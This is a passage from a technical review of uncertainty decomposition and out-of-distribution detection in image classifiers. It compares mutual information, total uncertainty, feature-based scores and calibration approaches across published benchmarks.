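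This complicates the case for the two-sided Lipschitz condition, whose lower bound prevents a network from giving images of two different cats nearly the same features. Such clustering does not harm detection if unfamiliar images stay outside the clusters. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores within each network, so their results do not show that tighter clusters improve detection overall.

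The vision transformer's features were less tightly clustered, and class means were less useful for judging whether an image was familiar. The most consistent scores for this model were GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients, and a reconstruction error, which measures how badly a compressed description of the training features fits a new image.

These rankings are not directly comparable with the AUROC results above. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how often a system accepts a wrong answer, and compared unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly. They also warn that the transformer's pre-training data may have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

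Feature-based scores also tend to do better on medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark in which Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most settings. Medical classifiers usually have few classes, so having many classes cannot be the only condition that favours feature-based scores.

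## Tests of how separate the two signals are and which detects better

For each image, the entropy identity gives the average entropy, which estimates data uncertainty, and the mutual information, which estimates model uncertainty. They work as separate signals only if they rank images differently. Even if they do, model uncertainty may not detect unfamiliar images better than data uncertainty, and using both may help little.

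### Whether the two estimates rank images differently

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The entropy identity applies to twelve of the methods because they produce a second-order distribution or samples from one. For each of these, the team ranked the ImageNet validation images by average entropy and by mutual information, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. The correlation stayed high when the team artificially added model uncertainty to the data, and when they used a different formula that compares the predictions with their geometric mean.

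The identity itself produces some of this correlation. Neither part can be negative, and they add up to the total uncertainty. If a clear photograph has a total of 0.02 bits, both parts must be 0.02 bits or less. If a difficult photograph has a total of 2 bits, at least one part must be 1 bit or more. So in a collection of many clear images and some difficult ones, both parts are low for the same clear images.

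The data also contribute to the correlation between the two signals. ImageNet has relatively few training examples in the regions where images are ambiguous, so model uncertainty is higher for ambiguous images too. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced average entropy with the entropy of labels that several people had given each image. The rank correlation between this label entropy and the methods' model uncertainty was at most 0.45, so they attribute the rest of the correlation to the formulas.

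That estimate is probably too low. Labels from a limited number of people are a noisy measure of the true class probabilities, and many images are tied on label entropy. Both problems weaken any correlation with the human labels. For almost all methods in the study, even the score that best matched the human labels had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with them. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore about as strong as any the study found, and the true overlap between data uncertainty and model uncertainty on ImageNet could be much larger.

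Even when the two estimates are highly correlated, one can detect an unfamiliar input that the other misses. Suppose 20 images have the same order under both estimates, except for a bus that has the fifth-lowest average entropy and the highest mutual information. The rank correlation is still 0.82, but only mutual information picks out the bus. The published correlations also come mainly from familiar images, among which such exceptions should be rare. They show that the two estimates are largely redundant on familiar images, but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

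Mucsányi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance was nearly unrelated to an ordinary network's score, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. They suggest using two different methods like these to get separate signals, instead of splitting one second-order distribution. Each score also has to be good at its own task, since even a random number would be unrelated to the network's score.

All these networks had finished training on large datasets. A follow-up study, *How Disentangled Are Your Classification Uncertainties?* (de Jong and colleagues, 2024), uses less training data, which should leave more model uncertainty to measure. Wimmer and colleagues had earlier found that average entropy falls as the training set grows, which suggests that the two estimates are also mixed together when there is less training data.

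### How well each estimate measures what it should

The human labels provide a direct test for data uncertainty. The correlations are modest, from 0.37 to 0.46, except for Mahalanobis distance, which had almost none. Mucsányi and colleagues consider its low correlation a strength, because a measure of model uncertainty should not respond to ambiguity.

Model uncertainty has no similar ground truth, so the team used a detection task. They mixed ordinary ImageNet images with an equal number from ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted copies. The corruptions reduced accuracy by 27%. The corrupted images still show known classes, so the task tests covariate shift, not semantic shift.

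Mahalanobis distance came first, but it was the only method the team fitted using these same corruptions. Its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger. DDU, which also measures how typical an image's features are, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

For the twelve methods with second-order distributions, the team tried 14 ways of turning each distribution into a single score and reported the best, which was often not a measure of disagreement. The best of these methods was the *shallow ensemble*, a single network with several output layers. With the estimates from the entropy identity instead of its best score, the shallow ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs no better than an ordinary network, even though its two estimates had the lowest correlation.

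The methods' rankings on small images poorly predicted their rankings on large ones. For nine of the study's 13 tasks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less.

Another test is whether the spread of the predictions contains the true class probabilities. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the shares of their votes as the true probabilities. They trained ensembles of ten networks and checked whether any weighted average of the ten predictions matched the vote shares. One did for only 3% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23% of synthetic shapes and 27% of magnetic resonance scans. Another method covered 83% of the scans, but its range of probabilities for each class averaged 0.67 wide, compared with 0.13 for the ensemble.

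These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. The bone images have about 15 labels each, so vote shares can take only certain values. If all 15 people choose the same class, its share is exactly 1, and the test allows an error of only 0.005. A network that gives that class a probability of 0.98 may be closer to the truth than the votes are. Still, the low coverage is a reason not to treat an ensemble's range as a reliable interval for the true probabilities.

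### Which measure of disagreement detects best

A detector based on model uncertainty also needs a formula for disagreement. Hofman and colleagues (2025) used the same predictions to calculate and compare the model-uncertainty parts of the log, Brier and zero-one losses. For the log loss, this part is mutual information. The table gives the AUROC for some of their tests.

| Familiar data | Method | Unfamiliar data | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
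|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of five | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of five | House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | House numbers | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | ImageNet-O | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | House numbers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet | Laplace | ImageNet-O | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

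Mutual information was best in every test. The zero-one measure cannot detect differences in confidence when the predictions favour the same class, as with the blurry cat.

The Brier measure was close behind on CIFAR-10 but sometimes far behind on ImageNet, perhaps partly because ImageNet has more classes. Suppose two networks each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. Their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two networks. But every probability is at most 0.01, so the squared differences are tiny and the Brier measure is only 0.005. The blurry cat has a higher Brier measure, 0.08, but lower mutual information, 0.17 bits. The Brier measure therefore ranks the blurry cat as less familiar than an image on which the networks disagree completely.

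These tests did not include total uncertainty or average entropy. They support mutual information as a measure of disagreement, but they do not show that disagreement is the best signal for detection.

The *probly* benchmark repeated the comparison with more methods, and mutual information again had the highest AUROC in almost every case. For a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet, mutual information scored 0.849 on NINCO, compared with 0.787 for the Brier measure and 0.780 for the zero-one measure. On selective prediction, the three losses gave nearly the same results. This comparison also used only model uncertainty for OOD detection.

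### The same networks with different scores

The main *probly* results compare 23 methods, each using the measure of model uncertainty from its original paper. The table shows some of the methods missing from the earlier comparison of feature-based methods, with the ordinary network and the deep ensemble for reference. The selective prediction column gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images rejected, and the other columns give AUROC.

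| Method | Selective prediction, ImageNet | Near-OOD, ImageNet | Far-OOD, ImageNet | Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
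| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The two deep-ensemble rows use the same ten trained networks. The *credal wrapper* builds a credal set from the networks' predictions and uses the entropy difference described earlier as its detection score. Changing the score improved detection in all four tests, by 0.008 to 0.024.

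One possible reason is that the entropy difference responds more strongly when only a few networks lose confidence. If nine networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the tenth gives it 0.5, the mutual information is only 0.10 bits, but the entropy difference is 0.71 bits. This helps detection if unfamiliar images often make only a few networks lose confidence, but it also makes the score sensitive to one badly trained network. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the entropy difference beat mutual information on CIFAR-10 but not on photographs of ships.

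Temperature scaling is a useful comparison because it needs only one network. It divides the logits by a number fitted on held-out familiar images, which makes the predictions more or less confident without changing the top class. Hofman and colleagues note that calibration methods like this one can capture only data uncertainty. Temperature scaling still had a slightly higher AUROC than the deep ensemble's mutual information on near-OOD images for ImageNet (0.788 against 0.783). The ensemble was better in the other three detection tests.

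The ImageNet results may understate how well disagreement can detect unfamiliar inputs, because the ensemble's networks all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. The CIFAR-10 networks started from different random weights, and their ensemble had a clearer lead over temperature scaling on near-OOD images.

An ensemble can predict well even when disagreement among its members does not help detect OOD inputs. Hofman and colleagues also tested an ensemble on CIFAR-10 whose ten members shared everything except the last layer. It scored 0.994 at selective prediction, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.993, but its mutual information scored at chance level for OOD detection, with 0.502 on near data and 0.498 on far data.

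The two evidential methods did worse than the ordinary network on every measure in the table. Hofman and colleagues see this as further evidence for the criticism that such methods do not represent model uncertainty faithfully. The Posterior Network may have done worse partly because, on ImageNet, it had to separate a thousand classes using only 16 features. It was also the worst method in the table at selective prediction.

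The labels "near" and "far" also hide differences between datasets. The deep ensemble's near-OOD result of 0.783 is the average of 0.849 on NINCO and 0.717 on SSB-hard, which contains classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes in appearance and meaning. NINCO was easier for the ensemble than both "far" datasets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815).

### Why total uncertainty is the right score for errors

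For selective prediction, theory supports total uncertainty. In their 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues prove that a system should accept images in order of their expected loss, starting with the lowest. Suppose there are n images and the j-th one to be accepted has expected loss c_j. After k acceptances, the average expected loss is (c_1 + ... + c_k)/k. Averaging this over all values of k gives

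(1/n) Σ_j w_j c_j, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + ... + 1/n

The weights fall as j grows, because images accepted early count in more of the averages. The sum is therefore smallest when the images with the lowest expected losses come first.

Total uncertainty is the expected loss according to the model's own second-order distribution. In the earlier examples, the clear cat, blurry cat and silhouette have total uncertainties of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5 under the zero-one loss. Accepting them in that order gives an expected loss of 0.16, averaged over accepting one, two and all three inputs. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, is zero for both the clear cat and the silhouette, so it puts the blurry cat last and cannot order the other two. The average is then 0.20 if the clear cat comes first and 0.35 if the silhouette does.

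The team found the same in experiments with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, on a forest-cover dataset and a dataset of poker hands. The table gives the area under the classification-error curve, where lower is better, for the zero-one version of each score.

| Score | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.225 | 0.236 |
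| Model uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.193 |

The proof relies on the predicted uncertainty matching the actual expected loss. The two are least likely to match for unfamiliar images, such as the fox that both networks classified as a cat with high confidence. The result therefore supports using total uncertainty to detect ordinary mistakes, but provides little evidence about how well it detects new classes.

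In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. But the evidential classifiers made more mistakes, so they lost this advantage when the team measured accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain images.

Total uncertainty also did well in active learning, where people usually argue for model uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two tables of numerical data and on CIFAR-10, and measured average accuracy as the number of labels grew. On one table, choosing the examples with the highest total uncertainty for labelling gave a deep ensemble an accuracy of 0.857, while choosing by mutual information gave 0.783. Choosing at random gave a single network 0.875. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.843 with either measure.

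This differs from the results on Dirty-MNIST, where nearly all the images in the pool were ambiguous. Hofman and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where a new label can be informative, and that CIFAR-10 has too few ambiguous images for the choice to matter much.

### Why the results on OOD detection seem to conflict

Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information did worse than both total uncertainty and average entropy. It ranked first in the 2025 paper, but that paper compared it only with other measures of disagreement, so the two results are compatible. The comparison between methods in *probly* doesn't show which signal detects unfamiliar inputs better either, because the networks differ as well as the scores.

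The most informative tests calculate all the scores from the same networks, as Xia and Bouganis did. Mukhoti and colleagues also did this, and found little difference between total uncertainty and mutual information in their CIFAR-10 ensembles.

All these scores are special cases of one formula. Let A be the average entropy and I the mutual information, and let a detector use the score

S = A + wI

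With w = 0 this is average entropy, with w = 1 it is total uncertainty, and as w grows, the ranking approaches that of mutual information. The entropy identity does not determine which w is best for detection. The better choice depends on how often familiar images are ambiguous, as the earlier calculation with clear cats and silhouettes showed.

Total uncertainty is therefore a sensible default for data like the common benchmarks, while a larger w suits more ambiguous data. An engineer who can collect realistic unfamiliar images could choose w by testing different values on them, but the chosen value might not suit other kinds of unfamiliar input.

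### A rule that rejects first and classifies second

Many systems, including DDU, use the two signals in sequence. They calculate a model uncertainty u(x), reject the input if u(x) is at or above a threshold θ, and otherwise classify it and report the softmax probabilities. Researchers often set θ so that the system rejects 5% of held-out familiar images.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call this rule *reject-or-classify* and find three faults in it. The decision to reject does not use the class probabilities, so the system may reject an image it could easily classify. The probability that an image is unfamiliar also jumps from 0 just below the threshold to 1 just above it. And u(x) may be on a different scale from the logits, or grow too slowly on unfamiliar images, and the rule cannot correct either problem.

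Their alternative treats "unfamiliar" as an extra class with its own logit. They take a held-out set of familiar images and relabel the 5% with the highest u(x) as members of this class. They then learn a curved function τ, which turns u(x) into a logit, by minimising the log loss on the relabelled set. The probability that an image is unfamiliar is

p_unfamiliar = exp(τ(u(x))) / [exp(τ(u(x))) + Σ_k exp(z_k)]

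The other classes share the same denominator, so the probabilities sum to one. The procedure needs no real outliers. The table shows the result using invented values for three images.

| Logits for cat, dog, fox | τ(u(x)) | Cat | Dog | Fox | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

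The last two images have the same model uncertainty, so reject-or-classify must accept both or reject both. Unified calibration rejects the one with weak evidence for every class and accepts the one with a high logit for "cat".

Accepting the last image is a mistake if it shows an unknown animal that the network confidently calls a cat, rather than an unusual cat. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this risk and show that unified calibration makes fewer errors on unfamiliar images only if the extra ones it rejects outnumber the extra ones it accepts. For example, if it rejects an extra 10% of unfamiliar images because their class predictions are weak, but accepts 4% that the older rule would have rejected, it makes 6 percentage points fewer errors on unfamiliar images than the older rule. If the two percentages were reversed, it would make 6 points more.

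Both rules were tested on ImageNet with four measures of u(x). The table gives the reject-or-classify error rate in percent, with the change from unified calibration in parentheses. Rejecting an image counts as an error in the first two rows, and accepting one counts as an error in the others.

| Test images | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet images | 25.2 (+0.2) | 34.1 (−0.5) | 27.4 (−0.3) |
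| Corrupted, known classes | 67.7 (+0.5) | 77.1 (+0.2) | 72.7 (+1.0) |
| SSB-hard | 84.8 (−1.7) | 47.2 (0.0) | 87.1 (−2.0) |
| NINCO | 77.2 (−2.2) | 30.8 (−0.4) | 73.3 (−5.1) |
| iNaturalist | 51.8 (−3.5) | 16.5 (−2.2) | 58.5 (−7.4) |
| Textures | 52.9 (−2.9) | 28.0 (−3.1) | 10.5 (−1.2) |

Unified calibration reduced errors on most of the unfamiliar datasets and made little difference on ordinary ImageNet images. It also improved *calibration* in most tests, bringing the stated probabilities closer to how often the system was right. The largest exception was nearest neighbours on artistic pictures of known classes, where calibration error rose by 2.9 percentage points.

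The choice of u(x) mattered much more than the choice of rule. On NINCO, the error rate was 77.2% with the maximum logit and 30.8% with Mahalanobis distance, while unified calibration changed each rate by at most 2.2 points. But with Mahalanobis distance, the error rate rose from 24.9% on the images used to set the threshold to 34.1% on new ImageNet images. This suggests that it rejected many of the new ImageNet images as unfamiliar, which would partly explain why it caught so many of the unfamiliar images in NINCO.

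The experiment does not show that two signals are better than one. The maximum logit comes from the same logits as the class probabilities, so it adds no separate source of information. Unified calibration still improved the results, so some of the gain must come from a better way of deciding when to reject. The two rules may also reject different shares of familiar images, and stricter rejection alone would catch more unfamiliar ones.

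### Whether a second detector is worth adding

Another approach is to run two detectors, one for each kind of uncertainty, and reject an input as out-of-distribution if either gives a high score. Ramneet Kaur and colleagues proposed a combined detector along these lines in 2021. It can catch both unfamiliar images on which the networks disagree and those for which every network spreads its probability roughly evenly across the classes.

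Adding a second detector also rejects more familiar images. If two independent scores each reject 5% of familiar images, rejecting on either score removes 9.75% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each score must reject only about 2.5%, so each catches fewer unfamiliar images. If the scores are strongly correlated, the second adds few false alarms but also few new detections. A second detector is worthwhile only if it catches more additional unfamiliar images than the stricter thresholds miss.

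A system that uses a separate threshold for each score, as Li and colleagues recommend, can record which score caused each rejection, so an operator knows how to respond.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* tested detectors on ordinary errors, changes in appearance and new classes. No specialised method beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range. Other scores have done better on new classes alone, but a method can gain on those and lose more on ordinary errors.

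### Familiar classes in unfamiliar test sets

Many of the differences between scores are only one or two hundredths of AUROC, so the quality of the test images matters. Some older OOD datasets for ImageNet include pictures of ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly recognises such a picture as familiar gets a lower AUROC as a result.

Suppose a share r of the supposedly unfamiliar images are really ordinary familiar ones. A detector cannot separate these from the familiar test images, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. If its AUROC on the truly unfamiliar images is A, the published figure will be

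(1 − r)A + 0.5r

With r = 10%, even a perfect detector scores only 0.95, and a true difference of 0.02 between two detectors shrinks to 0.018. The detectors keep the same order in this simple case, but the order can change if the misplaced images are unusual examples of their class, because a detector that wrongly flags unusual familiar images then gains an advantage.

*In or Out?* introduced the OOD dataset NINCO. According to Hofman and colleagues, its makers inspected each of its 5,879 images to make sure that none contained an object from the thousand ImageNet classes. The makers also released 2,715 checked images from eleven older OOD datasets.

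## Whether uncertainty about labels can reveal an unfamiliar input

Cleaner test sets make detectors easier to compare, but they cannot show whether uncertainty about labels is the right thing to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns which of the two labels fits an image better, but not whether either label fits at all. It can therefore confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane shares a few features with the dogs. The paper distinguishes *label uncertainty*, about which known label is correct, from *out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty*, about whether the input comes from the training distribution. The silhouette is familiar but has high label uncertainty, while the fox is unfamiliar but has low label uncertainty.

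### How often the two kinds of uncertainty come apart

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, then tested whether scores based on the logits could separate them from the new-class pictures in ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6. The test is deliberately hard because it keeps only the ambiguous familiar images. AUROC is an average over familiar images, so if a fifth of them had an AUROC of 0.6 and the rest had 0.85, the overall figure would still be 0.80.

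Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The logit scores did about as well as chance at detecting the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about ImageNet objects.

The team also tested 14 pre-trained networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist and measured FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images accepted. It averaged 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and more than 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy. Individual results varied widely. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer pre-trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images.

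| Network and score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50, maximum logit | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| Largest DINOv2, maximum softmax probability | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| Largest DINOv2, maximum logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

These error rates are too high for a system that relies on the detector alone, but label uncertainty is still some evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Softmax confidence usually detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC well above 0.5, even though it measures something else. The argument explains why this connection is not guaranteed, and it predicts which images the scores will get wrong.

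### What an oracle finds in the features

Detectors that use distances in feature space don't rely on label uncertainty, but Li and colleagues object that these detectors measure only whether an input's features are unusual. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537.

To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, the team trained an "oracle" for each network and each unfamiliar dataset. The oracle is a linear classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below perfect. The team's description of this shortfall as irreducible is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features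 that a linear one cannot.

In a second test, the team compressed the features to between 32 and 256 dimensions, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result on a particular unfamiliar dataset. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed for detection, but the distance gave too much weight to irrelevant dimensions. The dimensions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the best dimensions requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will be.

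### Whether more training data removes the signal

Model uncertainty is supposed to avoid the problem with ambiguous images, since different networks can make the same uncertain prediction for an ambiguous image. Li and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which a Bayesian learner has unlimited familiar data. The learner becomes certain of its parameters, so its model uncertainty disappears. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so model uncertainty cannot measure unfamiliarity.

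They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation, using a linear layer fitted to fixed features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training images grew, the plausible weights converged and detection worsened toward the level of a single network.

The score matters here. The team plotted the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, which has to approach a single network's confidence once the draws agree. Mutual information behaves differently. With two classes and N training images, the covariance of the weights is roughly G⁻¹/N once N is large, where G is a fixed matrix that depends on the training distribution. The gap between the logits then has variance

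v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x) / N

and when this variance is small, the mutual information is approximately

I(x) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) v(x)

where p is the probability of one class. Multiplying N by 100 divides every image's mutual information by 100, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged. The signal vanishes completely only in the infinite limit. The formula does show another weakness, which is that p(1 − p) is tiny for any image the network classifies confidently.

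The thought experiment also assumes that familiar data eventually settle what the model predicts everywhere. This is usually true of a linear layer, because it applies the same weights to every input. But a flexible model's predictions can remain undetermined wherever there are no data, as with the type-1 inputs in Young's example. Fellaji and Pennerath varied the size of the training set and found that mutual information detected house numbers well when large networks had plenty of data.

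### The prior decides what happens away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show that Bayesian inference alone does not determine whether a learner remains uncertain far from its training data. Suppose a learner considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once it has seen enough data from a small region to identify g as correct, it is certain everywhere, including far outside that region.

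A Gaussian process can behave in the opposite way. Its uncertainty about the output at a new input x* has the variance

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

where k measures the similarity of two inputs, the x_i are the training inputs and the β_i are weights. With the *RBF kernel*, which makes similarity fall with squared distance, the first term is constant and the second is large only near training data. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls where data appear. D'Angelo and Henning describe it loosely as a constant minus the density of the inputs.

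How much uncertainty remains away from the training data depends on how smooth the prior assumes the function to be. If the correlation between outputs falls as exp(−d) with distance d, then 86% of the prior variance remains one unit beyond the edge of the data, even if the learner knows the exact output at every point within the data's range. The RBF kernel assumes much smoother functions. In theory, knowing such a function exactly on one interval determines it everywhere, but a learner with a limited number of noisy observations remains uncertain far from the data.

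Ordinary networks do not necessarily resemble either process. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty of a ReLU network followed the data much less closely than that of the RBF process. Networks with cosine units came close to the RBF behaviour. Finite networks, sampled with an accurate but computationally intensive method, gave similar results, so crude approximations alone do not explain the poor behaviour. In one test on pairs of MNIST digits, the ReLU network was much less certain about one of the familiar digits than about one of the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures.

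Good detection can also conflict with good prediction. On data with a repeating pattern, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic process stayed confident outside the range of the data, because its prior assumed that the pattern repeats. If the pattern does continue, that confidence is justified, and a detector that flagged those inputs would reject good predictions. Low model uncertainty can thus mean that extrapolation is justified, or only that the prior was too narrow.

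### Errors that all plausible models share

Disagreement also leaves out any error that every model makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide a model's expected error into noise in the data, variance between trained models, and *bias*, which is the difference between the truth and the models' average prediction. Alamri and colleagues' grounding term describes the same kind of gap. Jiménez and colleagues show where the bias goes when a network predicts a number and also estimates the noise around it. If the true mean is f(x) and the network predicts f̂(x), the noise variance that minimises its loss is

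σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

Suppose the true mean is 1, the true noise variance is 0.01 and every network predicts 0.4. Each network estimates a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. The ensemble's estimated data uncertainty is high and its estimated model uncertainty is zero, although nearly all of the error comes from the networks. A similar failure occurred in an experiment with a function that oscillates rapidly in one region and has almost no noise there. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, so its errors were counted as noise and its estimated model uncertainty was low.

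That mechanism needs labels, because the networks adjust their noise estimates to the errors they make during training. They get no such correction for an unfamiliar image, so an error the networks share can just as easily look like confidence, as it does for the fox.

Deep ensembles also measure only part of the variance. Their members share one training set, so their spread does not reflect how predictions would change with a different one. Jiménez and colleagues included that effect by drawing 20 training sets and training 10 networks on each. A ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset underestimated the resulting variance, as did the other methods they tested. They recommend treating estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds. Even the larger experiment would not fully capture uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, because all 20 training sets come from the same distribution and none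 would contain a bus.

### What one label per input can check

Estimates of model uncertainty may be incomplete, and *Can we trust our models?*, a June 2026 paper, proposes a way to test them in classifiers with two classes. A classifier is *epistemically calibrated* if, for every second-order distribution it predicts, the share of positive labels among all inputs given that distribution equals the distribution's mean.

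The paper proves that for such a classifier, the spread of the predictions gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. Suppose all the networks predict 0.5 on one group of images, while on another group half predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05. The mean is 0.5 in both groups, so if the classifier is epistemically calibrated, half the labels in each group are positive, and knowing the spread does not help anyone guess a label.

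The theorem is about labels, so the spread could still separate a familiar group of images from an unfamiliar one with the same mean.

The more serious limitation is that the test barely constrains the spread. The paper gives an equivalent definition: the reported variance must match the average squared gap between the individual predictions and the true share of positives, r. If the predictions have mean m and variance V, that gap is

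(r − m)² + V

which equals V whenever r = m. Any spread passes if the mean is right. One could take a perfectly calibrated ordinary classifier and replace each probability p with the belief that the true probability is 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise. The new classifier would report the greatest possible model uncertainty for every input and still be epistemically calibrated. As Bengs and colleagues found for training, single labels do not reveal how wide the second-order distribution should be.

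### Two labels for the same input

Several labels per input reveal more. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose it gives many scans a probability of 50%. Either every one of these scans is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't, and the model cannot tell which is which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are "cast" in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the difference is obvious:

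| Opinions on one scan | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |

For an input with true class probabilities p_c, two independent labels differ with probability 1 − Σ_c p_c², which equals the data uncertainty under the Brier loss. The share of scans on which the doctors disagree therefore estimates the average data uncertainty. Total uncertainty under the same loss is 0.5 in both cases, so model uncertainty is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

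Ahdritz and colleagues build a general definition on this idea. A second-order predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the inputs that get the same prediction, the true class probabilities are distributed exactly as predicted. They prove that the average entropy then equals the true data uncertainty averaged over those inputs, and that the mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the true class probabilities from their mean. They assume nothing about how the data arise.

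Perfect higher-order calibration would require unlimited labels per input. With k labels, the approximation error shrinks as 1/√k, and two labels are enough for the Brier version. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) had already studied the two-label case by training models to predict pairs of answers. Multiple labels are easy to collect where several experts can judge the same image or a large model can label data for a smaller one, but impossible to collect for events that happen only once, such as a patient's eventual health outcome.

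The guarantee applies to averages over the distribution that supplied the labelled inputs. If a picture of a bus gets the same prediction as a group of ambiguous scans, it also gets the same estimate of data uncertainty, but the theorem does not guarantee that this estimate is correct for the bus. Asking two doctors to label the bus would not help, because it has no true probabilities for the labels used for the scans. If the doctors could answer "neither", that answer would become one of the classes, and the guarantee would cover only unfamiliar inputs of the kinds already collected. Higher-order calibration gives the split between data and model uncertainty a precise meaning on familiar inputs, but it does not make model uncertainty an OOD detector.

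### Modelling the inputs as well as the labels

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose a third quantity, *domain uncertainty*, to cover this gap. It concerns the input itself and comes from an estimate of p(x), the density of the training inputs. They combine it with the classifier's prediction in a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

An input can then have a low joint probability because its label is uncertain or because the input itself is improbable. The proposed method could therefore flag the fox even if every network confidently classified it as a cat.

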